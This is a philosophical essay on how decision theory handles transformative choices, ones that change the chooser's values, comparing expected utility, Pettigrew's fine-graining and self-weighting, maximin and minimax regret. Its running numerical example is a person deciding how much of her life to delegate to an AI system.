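# Precautionary and maximin decision rules for choices that change the chooser's values

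## Choices that change what the chooser values, and the example used throughout

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she is uncertain what her choice will lead to. Under its standard rule, she weighs how much she values each possible result by how probable it is, and her values are assumed to be fixed in advance. That assumption is harmless for most choices. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella will dislike getting wet as much in the evening as she did in the morning. But a person who has a first child, enters a monastery or emigrates may want different things afterwards. It is then unclear whether she should choose according to what she wants now or what she will want later, which she cannot yet identify.

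Philosophers call a choice transformative when the chooser cannot imagine its outcome beforehand and it may change what she values. They have not agreed on a rule for making such choices. Some keep the standard rule and add the chooser's future values to the list of things she is unsure about. Others adjust it for people who dislike risk or whose probabilities are vague. Some rules do not use probabilities at all. Maximin picks the option with the best worst outcome, and minimax regret picks the option that, at worst, falls least short of what the best choice would have given. Precautionary principles call for protective action against serious harm before anyone has established how probable it is.

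### Two kinds of transformation

Much of the current vocabulary comes from L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul (2015) calls an experience epistemically transformative when a person can find out what it is like only by having it. She illustrates this with Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a neuroscientist who knows every scientific fact about colour vision but has lived from birth in a colourless room. When Mary first sees red, she learns what seeing red is like, which her books could not teach her. Paul adds that before Mary leaves the room, she does not know which feelings red will stir in her, such as joy or fear. Even if she somehow knew it would be joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like, so she cannot know how much the experience will be worth to her.

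Paul's central case is having a first child. Nothing in the parent's past resembles the exhaustion and emotional intensity of carrying, bearing and looking after her own baby, so she cannot use past experience to predict what it will be like. The experience may also be personally transformative, meaning it radically changes what it is like to be her, perhaps by replacing her core preferences with very different ones. Paul thinks that for most people parenthood is both unlike anything they have experienced and personally transformative.

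A person can have one kind of transformation without the other. A diner who has never tasted durian, a Southeast Asian fruit that some people adore and others find repulsive, cannot say whether she would prefer it to pineapple, but her aims in life will be the same whichever she orders. The choice that opens Paul's *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the first chapter of her book on the subject, is at the other extreme. All of someone's friends have become vampires and urge her to follow. They are sincere, but their enthusiasm now reflects the preferences of vampires. Advice from people who have already made a transformative choice always has this difficulty to some degree.

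Philosophers dispute how much a person can know beforehand. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, notes that a childless person has already exercised many of the capacities that parenthood calls on, and that she can question parents who resemble her. She can at least be sure that having a child is better than slow dismemberment, and Chang thinks such knowledge is enough to give having a child a rough value. Elizabeth Harman similarly argues that helping to raise a much younger sibling teaches a good deal about being a parent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, Paul replies that Harman may then already have had the transforming experience, so that becoming a parent would no longer transform her. This reply preserves the definition, but it means that fewer choices count as transformative the more relevant experience the chooser has.

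Chang's second point is that something other than how an experience feels can change a person. A pill that scrambles the brain would transform someone without any revealing experience, and military training may change a cadet through the process of training itself, however the cadet experiences it.

### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

Some thirty years before Paul's book, the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described decisions that exchange one set of values for another. *Opting*, her essay for the 1984/85 yearbook of Berlin's Wissenschaftskolleg, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. A big decision, or case of "opting", is likely to transform the chooser's beliefs and utilities. It is irrevocable, or nearly so, and the chooser knows all this when deciding. Afterwards, the rejected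 option remains a possible standard for judging how the chooser's life has gone. Because the decision changes how the chooser forms and weighs beliefs and desires, it creates what Ullmann-Margalit calls a new rationality base, against which later actions can be judged rational or irrational. The chooser cannot predict this new base and can only reason from the old one.

A note in Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006), the later version of the essay, gives the example of a man who hesitated to have children because he did not want to become the "boring type" his friends had become as parents. He finally had a child, became boring in just the way he had foreseen, and was happy. His earlier self had not wanted the preferences that his later self was glad to have. Ullmann-Margalit leaves open whether he chose rightly, and on behalf of which self anyone could answer that question.

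Ullmann-Margalit did suggest a modest strategy of breaking the decision into small, reversible steps. Someone offered an academic chair in a country she has never seen might teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide. Small steps also carry a danger, which Ullmann-Margalit calls drifting. A person makes a series of decisions that each look small, and sees only in retrospect that together they determined the course of her life.

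### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility function assigns each outcome a number that measures how much someone values it. On one view, these numbers only summarise a person's preferences, so an observer could work them out from what she prefers. Paul takes them to measure something psychologically real, such as the strength of a preference. Her reading suits transformative choices better, because a person who is still making up her mind cannot consult a summary of preferences she has not yet formed.

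A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability. If *a* is an option, *s* ranges over the ways the world might turn out, *P* is the chooser's credence and *u* her utility function, then

EU(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

and the standard rule tells her to choose the option for which this sum is highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a bet. The Kansas City Chiefs have a 50 per cent chance of winning the Super Bowl, and a $100 stake brings a gain of $105 if they do. With dollars standing in for utility, the bet is worth 0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5, and staying out is worth 0, so the standard rule favours betting. Maximin favours staying out, because the worst that can come of betting is the loss of $100.

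Both rules need a value for every outcome. Paul holds that a chooser facing a transformative choice does not have these values, a claim the next section examines. A milder diagnosis is that she can describe several utility functions, each of which gives every outcome a value, but does not know which one she will hold after the choice. These are her candidate utility functions.

### Risk, imprecision, ignorance and unawareness

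How serious that lack is depends on her evidence. Under risk, she knows the probabilities, as a roulette player does. With imprecise probabilities, her evidence narrows them down without fixing them. She might know only that some outcome is between 20 and 60 per cent likely. Theorists represent her beliefs by a credal set, the set of probability assignments she has not ruled out. Under ignorance, in the technical sense, she has a list of the possibilities but no probabilities for them. Under unawareness, the list is incomplete, and she may well know that it is.

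Deep uncertainty is uncertainty in which the evidence does not fix single probabilities, and perhaps not the list of possibilities or their values either. The term comes from policy analysis. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* applies it where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes. Transformative choices involve a similar disagreement about value, but it is between one person's earlier and later selves, and only the earlier self is present to make the choice.

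Uncertainty about one's own future utility function can take any of these forms, because people differ in how much they can learn from those who chose before them. Where many have made the same choice, surveys might supply probabilities. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that if, say, 95 per cent of new parents surveyed would rather be childless again, a prospective parent has a 95 per cent chance of ending up with that preference. She then faces plain risk. Sarah Moss's work on probabilistic knowledge shows why this inference is fragile. Suppose half of all mothers report childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who does not know whether she will have an epidural cannot simply adopt the figure of a half, and something like a range of probabilities seems a more honest way to state what she knows. Someone among the first to make a choice has no such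 figures, though she may still be able to name the kinds of person she could become.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, treat transformative choices as cases of unawareness. They argue that a prospective parent does not know what the possible experiences are, which is a less ordinary problem than not knowing which of several familiar experiences she will have. She may discover a kind of tiredness she had never considered, one that still lets her function reasonably well. Or she may find that her enjoyment of the child's company depends on how sociable the child is, which she had not thought to ask about. Steele and Stefánsson add a column headed "??" to the table of outcomes for whatever she has failed to list, and argue that she can still choose rationally. They acknowledge that their case for this diagnosis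 is mainly negative, because it rests on milder kinds of uncertainty seeming too unremarkable to explain what Paul describes. The argument is reasonable for Paul's examples, but it does not show that every choice that changes someone's values leaves her with an incomplete list of outcomes.

Assigning probabilities to a person's candidate utility functions also assumes that her future values are a fact about the world that she doesn't know. In *Types of uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler distinguish this kind of uncertainty, about the state of the world, from what they call ethical uncertainty, in which a person cannot assign precise utilities to consequences. The assumption makes the problem tractable, but someone who thinks that her future values are partly up to her could reject it.

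### The running example

A person can let an AI system make decisions on her behalf, or refuse and keep making them herself. Under limited delegation, the system handles bounded matters, such as her bills, travel and insurance, and she can take any of them back when she likes. Under broad delegation, it makes most of her decisions, including where she works, how she invests and which medical treatment she accepts. Broad delegation is hard to undo, partly because of contracts and accounts and partly because after a few years she would be out of practice at making decisions.

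Broad delegation looks like a transformative choice, because she has never lived that way and doing so might change what she cares about. She could come to find her old attachment to deciding things a little quaint, or learn only then how much it had meant to her. Suppose she has narrowed the possibilities to three candidate utility functions. Under the autonomy function, she values running her own life. Under the results function, she values how well things turn out, whoever decides. Under the mixed function, she values both.

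| Option | Autonomy function | Mixed function | Results function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Limited delegation | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| Broad delegation | 5 | 60 | 100 |

The numbers are invented. Every rule will be applied to the same table, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the rules and any probabilities they need. Each column shows how she would score the three options if she came to hold that function. Limited and broad delegation tie under the mixed function, but limited delegation scores 35 points higher under the autonomy function and broad delegation scores 25 points higher under the results function. By convention, each function is scaled so that refusing scores 50. This does not mean that refusing would be equally good for her whichever person she became, and a later section covers whether the three columns share a scale at all.

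The table has no column for values that she has failed to think of. It presents each score as certain, although the system might serve her well or badly, and it leaves out everyone else whom her decisions affect. It also doesn't show how her choice affects which function she ends up with, though years of broad delegation would presumably make some functions more likely than others. Refusing may change her too. Ullmann-Margalit remarks that a person who turns down a new life may not find the old one quite what it was, because the rejected option stays with her. The table also omits drifting, in which someone who starts with limited delegation could add one matter after another until she has delegated broadly without ever deciding to.

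Her present values do not appear either, unless they match one of the columns. A post on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, illustrates why this matters with the offer of a year's pass to Disney World that becomes valid only when the buyer turns 80. A buyer who loves Disney World now will pay a high price for the pass if she consults only her present values, but very little if she consults the values she can expect to have at 80.

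## Expected utility when future values are one more unknown

Paul claims that a person facing a transformative choice lacks some of the utilities she needs. For example, a woman deciding whether to adopt a child can estimate how likely her application is to succeed, but not how much she would value success, because she does not yet know what being a parent is like for her. This leaves one cell of her decision table blank, so the expected utility of applying is undefined.

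Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out Paul's argument as a series of premises. Some life decisions may lead to an epistemically transformative experience. A person who does not know what an experience is like cannot rationally judge its value for her, and without that value she cannot rationally choose between options that might lead to it. It follows that remaining childless is no more rational than having a child. They also show that the argument extends to almost every decision, because almost every decision carries some chance of a new kind of experience. Someone who accepts a first date, for example, has some credence, however small, that it will end in parenthood, and a complete calculation would need a utility for that outcome too. This breadth makes it likely that one of the premises is false, and Paul has since confined the argument to high-stakes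 choices.

A person could ignore the unknown value of the experience and choose using only the values she knows. Paul replies that the unknown value can always outweigh the known ones. Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, accepts this and tries to limit the risk for people who already want the new life. If the transformative outcomes such a person wanted in the past turned out well, and testimony suggests that this one will too, she can infer that its unknown value is positive. She may then choose it if its known value alone is at least as high as the total value of every alternative. Few options will pass that test, and it does not help someone who does not know whether she wants the change.

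Paul's other challenge would remain even if the chooser could fill in every cell. Suppose she now values time with friends above time with family, and knows that adopting would reverse this preference. She should not adopt according to her present utilities, but she should according to the utilities she would have as a parent. Expected utility theory doesn't settle which utilities to use.

### Building the unknown utility into the states

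In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew offers a separate fix for each challenge. The one for missing utilities, known as fine-graining, uses decision theory's existing method for handling things the chooser doesn't know. An applicant who is unsure whether an agency will accept her lists success and failure as two states of the world. If she knows that 12 per cent of applications succeed, she gives success a credence of 0.12. Pettigrew suggests that she treat her own future utility the same way.

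She first lists the utility functions she might turn out to have, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ. She then splits each state *s* into *n* finer states, each of which specifies both how the world is and which function is hers. No cell is blank any longer, because the utility of an option in the state "*s*, and my function is *u*ᵢ" is simply *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*). Finally she assigns each finer state a credence, on the supposition that she performs the act in question, and calculates as usual:

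EU(*a*) = Σₛ Σᵢ *P*(*s* and *u*ᵢ, supposing *a*) × *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*).

Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, supposes that 30 per cent of parents give being a parent a utility of −12, 60 per cent give it 3 and 10 per cent give it 10. If a woman takes these figures as her credences and is sure that an agency would accept her, her expected utility of becoming a parent is 0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8. The result is negative, even though 70 per cent of parents give being a parent a positive utility, because the other 30 per cent give it such a low one. She should apply only if staying childless is worth less than −0.8 to her.

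She can do all this without knowing what parenthood is like, since she needs only credences about how much she would value it. Dougherty and colleagues defend this view with the example of the "Mystery Closet", a fairground attraction that gives visitors an experience almost nobody has had before. Thousands have entered, and all of them have said that they greatly valued it. A newcomer has no idea what happens inside, but she has excellent evidence that she would like it.

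Behaviour can also be evidence of an experience's value. Anyone can see that a dog racing about on a beach is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. Similar experiences can provide evidence too, as Harman's case of the much younger sibling suggested. These ordinary sources of evidence are enough to refute the premise that a person must know what an experience is like before she can judge its value.

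### The example with credences added

The person deciding how much to delegate to an AI system has already listed her candidate utility functions, so she only needs a credence for each. Let *q* be her credence that she will hold the autonomy function, and suppose she splits the remainder equally between the mixed function and the results function.

| Option | Expected utility | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.4 | *q* = 0.7 |
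|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Limited delegation | 67.5 − 27.5*q* | 62 | 56.5 | 48.25 |
| Broad delegation | 80 − 75*q* | 65 | 50 | 27.5 |

Broad delegation has the highest expected utility when *q* is below about 0.26, limited delegation when *q* is between about 0.26 and about 0.64, and refusing when *q* is higher. If limited delegation were not available, she should delegate broadly whenever *q* was below 0.4.

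The equal split matters because limited and broad delegation tie under the mixed function, so her credence in that function doesn't affect the choice between them. Broad delegation has the higher expected utility whenever her credence in the results function is more than 1.4 (35/25) times *q*.

Her credences should also depend on what she does. Suppose years of broad delegation would leave her a 10 per cent chance of holding the autonomy function, while limited delegation would leave her a 30 per cent chance. Broad delegation then scores 72.5 and limited delegation 59.25. Part of that lead arises because broad delegation weakens the attachment to autonomy that would have led her to judge it a mistake. Fine-graining cannot discount this part of the lead, because it counts only the values she will have afterwards.

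### Averaging over past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's other repair, the aggregate utility solution, brings her earlier values back in. A local utility function measures how much a person values outcomes at one moment of her life. To score an outcome, she takes the local utility that each of her selves, past, present and future, assigns to it, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. The total is her global utility, and she uses it in the expected utility calculation. With weights β₁ to βₙ for the moments of her life, the global utility of an outcome *o* is

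*u*(*o*) = β₁*lu*₁(*o*) + β₂*lu*₂(*o*) + … + βₙ*lu*ₙ(*o*).

The sum makes sense only if the different selves' utilities share a scale, a condition discussed in the next section. *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* (Randell 2023) compares the procedure to combining the judgements of a group made up of one person's different selves.

In the example, suppose she now holds the autonomy function and has a credence of 0.2 that she will keep it, whatever she chooses. Let *w* be the weight on her present self and 1 − *w* the weight on the self she will become. Refusing still scores 50, limited delegation scores 62 − 22*w* and broad delegation scores 65 − 60*w*. Broad delegation remains best only while *w* is below about 0.08. Limited delegation is then best until *w* reaches about 0.55, and above that she should refuse.

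So a small weight on her present values can change which option is best, and the result depends a good deal on which selves she counts. If she weights the present year and the next forty equally, *w* is about 0.02 and she should delegate broadly. If she also counts thirty earlier adult years in which she valued running her own life, the autonomy function gets a weight of about 0.44, and limited delegation narrowly beats refusing.

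Pettigrew does not claim to have settled how a person should set these weights. A person might give more weight to selves whose values resemble her present ones. A left-wing voter could then largely ignore the right-wing pensioner she may become. But if a childless person chose not to adopt because she discounted her future self as a parent, whose values were so unlike her own, she would seem to have gone wrong. Consulting her second-order utilities, meaning how much she values having certain values, does not obviously help, because these may change as well. Someone who now values caring more about friends than family may value caring more about family once she is a parent. Paul has raised a related worry that the present self sets the weights, and the transformed self might set them quite differently.

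Two cases in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) show why it is uncomfortable to count only present values or only future ones. Aneri must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. Police work would frustrate her as she is now, but she expects the job to make her value conformity more. It would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones. If only future fit counted, she should join the police for that slight advantage. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. She could avoid the risk by waiting three months. Yet if she conceived now, she would probably come to love that child so much that she would not wish she had waited. Few people would consider her later gladness a good reason to conceive now, which suggests that present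 values should carry some weight even when the chooser knows she will lose them.

### What people choose when offered different values

Zimmerman and Ullman used a similar weighting to describe how people actually reason. They asked participants recruited online to imagine two doors, one leading to five minutes of mildly painful electric shock and the other to five minutes of petting a puppy. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the shock at about −65 and the puppy at about +70. In one experiment, about 71 per cent said they would first press a button that made the puppy 20 points more pleasant for five minutes. In another, 31 of 64 participants (48 per cent) said they would press a button that made them enjoy the shock more than the puppy.

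Someone who cared only about the enjoyment of whichever self she became would press both buttons. Zimmerman and Ullman explain the drop with a model in which the chooser gives a weight of about 0.1 to her present utilities and the rest to those of the transformed self. The average ratings make this figure plausible. If the button raised the shock to 90, a person with a weight of 0.1 on her present dislike would score it at 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 65 = 74.5, close to the 70 she gives the puppy, so one would expect participants to split roughly evenly. In the delegation example, the same weight changes the result from a narrow win for broad delegation to an even narrower win for limited delegation, 59.8 to 59.

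The experiments are weak evidence about real transformations because the scenarios were imaginary and the changes lasted five minutes. Zimmerman and Ullman also point out that the same result could occur if a tenth of people cared only about their present values and everyone else ignored theirs. Some participants may object to anyone altering their preferences. Over a quarter declined even the improved puppy, one of them saying it was "like taking a drug".

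A third experiment replaced the change of preference with a change of belief. Participants did not know which door hid the puppy, and the button would make them certain that it was on the left without giving them any evidence about where it was. Only 24 of 64 would press it (37.5%, though the published figure is 32%). People seem more willing to accept a future self's tastes than its unfounded beliefs. Pettigrew's weighted sum has the same asymmetry, since the chooser combines the utilities of several selves but uses her current credences.

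### Is it inauthentic to consult the statistics?

Paul accepts that a chooser can split the states and assign them credences, but she objects to where the credences come from. Someone choosing between chocolate and strawberry ice cream can imagine eating each. A prospective parent cannot imagine parenthood in this way, so she has to rely on what other people report. Drawing on Sartre, Paul thinks that a person who decides like this gives up her own perspective, no longer owns the decision, and faces a future set by "Big Data or Big Morality".

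Pettigrew answers that following other people's values is very different from using their reports as evidence about one's own. Suppose a survey of a random sample finds that 70 per cent of respondents value being a parent highly, and a reader adopts 0.7 as her credence that she will too. If she then learned that the respondents' values differed drastically from hers in every other part of life, she would abandon the figure, whereas someone who simply deferred to the majority would have no reason to. Dougherty and colleagues say the demand that a choice be "first-personal" may mean that the chooser should imagine the outcome from the inside, or that she should aim to satisfy her own preferences. They think authenticity plausibly requires the second, and testimony can help a person do that.

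Khan raises another objection to Paul's contrast. Paul's example is Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy and gives up the idea after reading the survey evidence. Paul regards the original wish as authentic and the revised one as inauthentic. But in later work Paul says that authentic choice requires imaginative acquaintance with the outcome. Sally never had that, so by Paul's own definition her wish for a child was no more authentic than her decision against one. This seems right, and it means Paul needs another account of authenticity.

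Khan also argues that standard decision theory never required Sally to change her mind. If utilities only summarise a person's preferences, rationality requires only that those preferences be consistent, so Sally may keep her wish as long as it fits with her other preferences. This argument helps Sally, who already has a preference, more than it helps someone who is still trying to form one.

For the second kind of person, Khan raises a difficulty that also bears on Pettigrew's repairs. If utilities are psychologically real, as Paul holds, there must be some reason why people should maximise their expected value. The usual justification is a theorem showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if she were maximising the expected value of some utility function, but it does not show that this function matches the utilities in her mind. She also cannot appeal to good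 average results over many gambles, because she will make a choice like this only once or twice in her life. Khan allows that some less standard theories, including Pettigrew's, could supply a reason.

### Whether the statistics describe her

Sarah Moss objects to fine-graining for a different reason. She argues that credences taken from statistics usually fall short of knowledge, and that people should act on what they know. She holds that a credence can count as knowledge, just as a belief can. Someone who knows that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads has a credence of 0.6 that counts as knowledge. Someone who got the figure from a usually reliable expert who made it up this time has the same credence, but it does not count as knowledge.

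Survey figures rarely give the chooser such knowledge because she belongs to many groups whose figures may differ, as Moss's epidural example illustrates. If she can't rule out that another group's figures are a better guide, her credence isn't knowledge, at least when the stakes are high enough for the differences to matter. She then has no reason to follow the calculation based on that credence.

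Pettigrew points out that this would apply equally to a doctor prescribing a treatment that cured 98 per cent of trial patients, so it cannot explain what is special about transformative choices. That is a good reply on Paul's behalf, but it doesn't show that Moss is wrong. In his main answer, Pettigrew concedes that a credence copied from a single statistic isn't even justified if the chooser knows that other groups might be relevant. But she can do better by forming credences about how the figures might differ among people like her, and using them to adjust her estimate.

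In the delegation example, suppose 20 per cent of people who have delegated broadly turned out to hold the autonomy function. With no other evidence, the chooser would set *q* at 0.2 and delegate broadly. But she has always been unusually independent, and she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the figure for people like her is 50 per cent and a 70 per cent chance that it is also 20 per cent. Her credence should then be 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.29, which gives limited delegation the higher expected utility, 59.5 against 58.3.

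Moss could reply that an adjusted credence still falls short of knowledge, because the chooser may have overlooked some trait that matters. Pettigrew thinks that standard is too high, since hardly anyone knows every cause that bears on whether it will rain in the next ten minutes. This seems a fair answer where the chooser has some basis for the adjustment. In the example, the result depended entirely on the 30 per cent figure, and someone among the first to delegate broadly would have little to base it on.

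### Refusing the unknown because it is unknown

John Collins doubts that fine-graining takes ignorance seriously enough. Once the chooser has assigned probabilities to her possible utilities, a venture into the unknown becomes an ordinary gamble. At *q* = 0.2 she would be irrational to refuse both kinds of delegation, however uneasy she felt about what she would become. Collins thinks decision theory should allow rational neophobia, a refusal of the unknown because it is unknown. He suggests that Isaac Levi's theory, which allows indeterminate utilities (explained in a later section), might do so.

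A defender of expected utility could include the unease in the utilities. Zimmerman and Ullman do something like this in a model of how people choose unfamiliar foods, where a food's utility is the sum of its expected taste and a term for novelty, which may be positive or negative. In the example, at *q* = 0.2, refusing would have the highest expected utility if she subtracted more than 15 points from broad delegation and more than 12 from limited delegation for their novelty. This describes someone who dislikes novelty much as she might dislike bitterness. It less clearly describes someone who declines because she has no idea how much she would value the result, since she may have no number to subtract.

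Paul's proposal allows for such attitudes. The chooser asks how much she values finding out what the new life is like, instead of how good it would be, and a neophobe can answer that she would rather not find out. But neophobia looks more reasonable in some cases than in others. It would be odd to refuse the Mystery Closet merely because its contents were unfamiliar, after it had delighted thousands of visitors. Much of the appeal of Collins's objection therefore seems to come from cases where the chooser has too little evidence to assign credences at all.

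### When no credence is justified

Dougherty and colleagues admit that it is often hard to assign a probability to an outcome, but they deny that this has anything special to do with transformation. They borrow an example from Adam Elga in which a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is unclear how confident an onlooker should be that the next object will be another tube of toothpaste. Testimony about major life changes can be just as hard to turn into a probability.

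If the chooser has no credence for some outcome, the expected utility of an option that might lead to it is undefined (Carr 2015). She might then treat her three candidate functions as equally likely, which gives *q* = 1/3 and favours limited delegation by 58.3 to 55. But the result depends on how she lists the functions. Suppose she divides the results function in two, according to whether she would care more about health or about money, and leaves the scores unchanged. With four equally likely functions, *q* falls to 1/4, which favours broad delegation by 66.25 to 62.5, although she has learned nothing new.

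More often her evidence will only narrow *q* to a range. Pettigrew holds that she may then adopt any credence in that range and must choose according to the one she adopts. If the range is 0.1 to 0.5, she may delegate broadly or to a limited extent, but may not refuse. If it is 0.1 to 0.7, she may also refuse.

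## Measuring the values of different possible selves on one scale

At *q* = 0.2, broad delegation had an expected utility of 65 because a 5 from the autonomy function and a 100 from the results function went into the same sum. Adding them makes sense only if a point is worth the same in both functions, and nothing about the functions guarantees that it is.

### What a utility function leaves open

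Utility is like temperature in that scales with different zeros and units can represent the same facts. A rise from 10 to 30 °C is twice as large as a rise from 10 to 20 °C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50 degrees.

A utility function likewise fixes the order of the outcomes and the ratios of the differences between them. If *u* represents someone's values, so does α*u* + β for any positive α and any β. Changing β moves the zero, and changing α changes the unit. Under the autonomy function, going from refusing to limited delegation lowers utility by 10 points, and going from limited to broad delegation lowers it by 35. Changing the unit changes both numbers but not their ratio, 3.5.

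John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's method uses gambles to find these ratios. In Pettigrew's account, a person first gives her worst outcome any number *a* and her best outcome any larger number *b*. For an outcome *o* in between, she finds the probability *p* at which she would be indifferent between having *o* for certain and taking a gamble with a chance *p* of the best outcome and 1 − *p* of the worst. Her utility for *o* is then (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. If her worst outcome has utility 0, her best has utility 10 and she is indifferent at 75 per cent, *o* has utility 7.5.

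A woman with the autonomy function would be indifferent between limited delegation and a gamble with a 7/9 chance of refusing and a 2/9 chance of broad delegation. With the results function, she would swap limited delegation for an even chance of refusing or broad delegation. She would accept the same gambles if every gap in the results column were half as large, so we cannot tell from the gambles she accepts how much a point in one column is worth in another.

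Pettigrew thinks we can also compare the strength of different selves' desires, which he, like Paul, treats as psychologically real. He notes that it affects how much a person hopes for something and how disappointed she is without it, as well as which gambles she takes. Gambles are a way to measure it, but they are sometimes inaccurate, because someone may want a thing badly and still not risk much to get it.

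### When the risk is part of the value

Randell argues that gambles will mismeasure values in many transformative choices in particular, because the chooser has to imagine getting each outcome for certain. Mountaineers value climbing partly for its danger, and a climb without the danger would be a different experience. Similarly, Randell argues, a new teacher with jaded colleagues who stays committed to her students may be proud of having done so despite the risk of becoming like them. She would have less to be proud of if she were guaranteed never to become jaded.

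One reply is to include the risk in the description of the outcome, so that the climber evaluates "reaching the summit after a dangerous climb". Randell objects that a danger the climber is certain to overcome isn't a danger. This seems too quick, since a climber who is safely home knows she survived but doesn't conclude that the climb was safe. Randell's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the method assumes a chance of something good is valuable only for the sake of the good thing, while the new description counts the value of the chance itself as part of the outcome.

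Randell also doubts that testimony avoids the problem. If other people's reported utilities already include the value of the risks they ran, those people must have measured their utilities in some other way. A chooser who adopts their figures may also overlook the risks that would change her.

In the delegation example, the argument applies most directly to refusing. Someone who values running her own life may value it partly because her decisions can go wrong, and gambles over guaranteed outcomes would then understate how much she prefers refusing. The effect can also go the other way, since Randell allows that some risks only make an experience worse, such as the dangers parents accept on a child's behalf. Randell also allows that some transformative experiences involve little risk. The argument gives a reason to distrust the gamble method in certain cases, but it doesn't provide a more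 accurate value.

### The comparisons each rule needs

Economists encountered the problem of scales when they tried to combine the preferences of different people. Amartya Sen and others working on social choice distinguished comparing levels, such as whether Ann is better off than Bob, from comparing units, such as whether Ann would gain more from a policy than Bob would lose. A government that wants the largest total benefit only needs to compare units, but one that gives priority to the worst-off person must compare levels. According to Pettigrew, R. A. Briggs was the first to raise the corresponding question about one person's different selves, in 2015.

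The rules for the delegation choice differ in the same way. Maximin compares the lowest score of each option, so it needs levels that are comparable across columns. Expected utility needs comparable units, and so does minimax regret, which compares shortfalls from the best option in each column. The table below shows how each rule is affected when one column is rescaled in a way that would not change the person's choices among gambles.

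| Scale | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected utility at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | Refuse | Limited | Broad (65 against 62 for limited) |
| Every autonomy score raised by 30 | Limited | Limited | Broad (71 against 68) |
| Results scores moved halfway to 50 | Refuse | Limited | Limited (57 against 55 for broad) |
| Autonomy scores moved halfway to 50 | Refuse | Broad | Broad (69.5 against 63) |

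Raising the autonomy scores by 30 turns 50, 40 and 5 into 80, 70 and 35. The worst score for refusing is now 50, from the other two columns, while the worst score for limited delegation rises from 40 to 60, so maximin switches to limited delegation. Every option's expected utility rises by the same 30*q*, so their ranking by expected utility doesn't change. The shortfalls within the column don't change either.

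Halving the gaps in the results column does not change the three worst scores, but it reduces the benefit of broad delegation enough to reverse a narrow expected-utility verdict. Minimax regret is just as sensitive to units. Halving the gaps in the autonomy column lowers the largest regret from broad delegation from 45 to 22.5, just below the possible regret of 25 from limited delegation under the results function.

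Maximin needs even less than this suggests, because it uses only the order of the scores across all three columns. Squaring every number in the table would preserve that order, so maximin's choice would stay the same. At *q* = 0.4, however, squaring would change the expected-utility choice from limited to broad delegation.

Expected utility can ignore levels only if the choice doesn't affect which self she becomes. Suppose again that her chance of holding the autonomy function would be 10 per cent after broad delegation and 30 per cent after limited delegation, and that it would be 60 per cent after refusing. Refusing scores 50, limited delegation 59.25 and broad delegation 72.5. Adding 50 points to every autonomy score changes these totals to 80, 74.25 and 77.5, which moves refusing from last place to first. The added points reward being someone who values autonomy, and refusing is the option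 most likely to keep her that way. Pettigrew concludes more generally that when different options lead to different selves, a chooser who averages their utilities must fix the zero as well as the unit.

### Why a score of 50 for refusing is not neutral

The table scores refusing at 50 under every function. The choice of number makes no difference to expected utility with fixed credences or to minimax regret, but it nearly determines what maximin recommends. The worst score for refusing is 50 by stipulation, so maximin rejects any option that even one candidate self ranks slightly below refusing. If limited delegation scored 49 under the autonomy function and 1,000 under the other two, maximin would still require her to refuse.

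The convention is also hard to believe as a claim about levels. Equal scores for refusing imply that a woman with the autonomy function, who would have exactly the life she wanted, would be no more satisfied than a woman with the results function, who would have the worst of the three lives open to her. If refusing scored only 20 under the results function, and the other scores under that function also fell by 30 points, the lowest scores would be 20 for refusing, 40 for limited delegation and 5 for broad delegation, so maximin would then select limited delegation.

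The status quo may be a poor anchor for the scales, despite its familiarity, because the person who changes may come to see it quite differently. Pettigrew gives a more general reason to distrust any such anchor, which is that a complete description of an outcome includes everything the person cares about, so a change in one of her values shifts the worth of nearly every outcome. If Aneri, who was choosing between the police and conservation, comes to value conformity more, outcomes that involve conformity become more valuable to her and the others less.

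Another convention assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Pettigrew rejects this zero-one rule because it would make someone's ordinary pleasures more valuable whenever she imagined a new worst horror, which would become the new zero and move those pleasures up the scale. Ted Lockhart's version, proposed for moral theories, avoids this problem by using only the best and worst options in the decision at hand.

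With 100 in place of 1, Lockhart's convention gives these scores.

| Option | Autonomy function | Mixed function | Results function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Limited delegation | 78 | 100 | 50 |
| Broad delegation | 0 | 100 | 100 |

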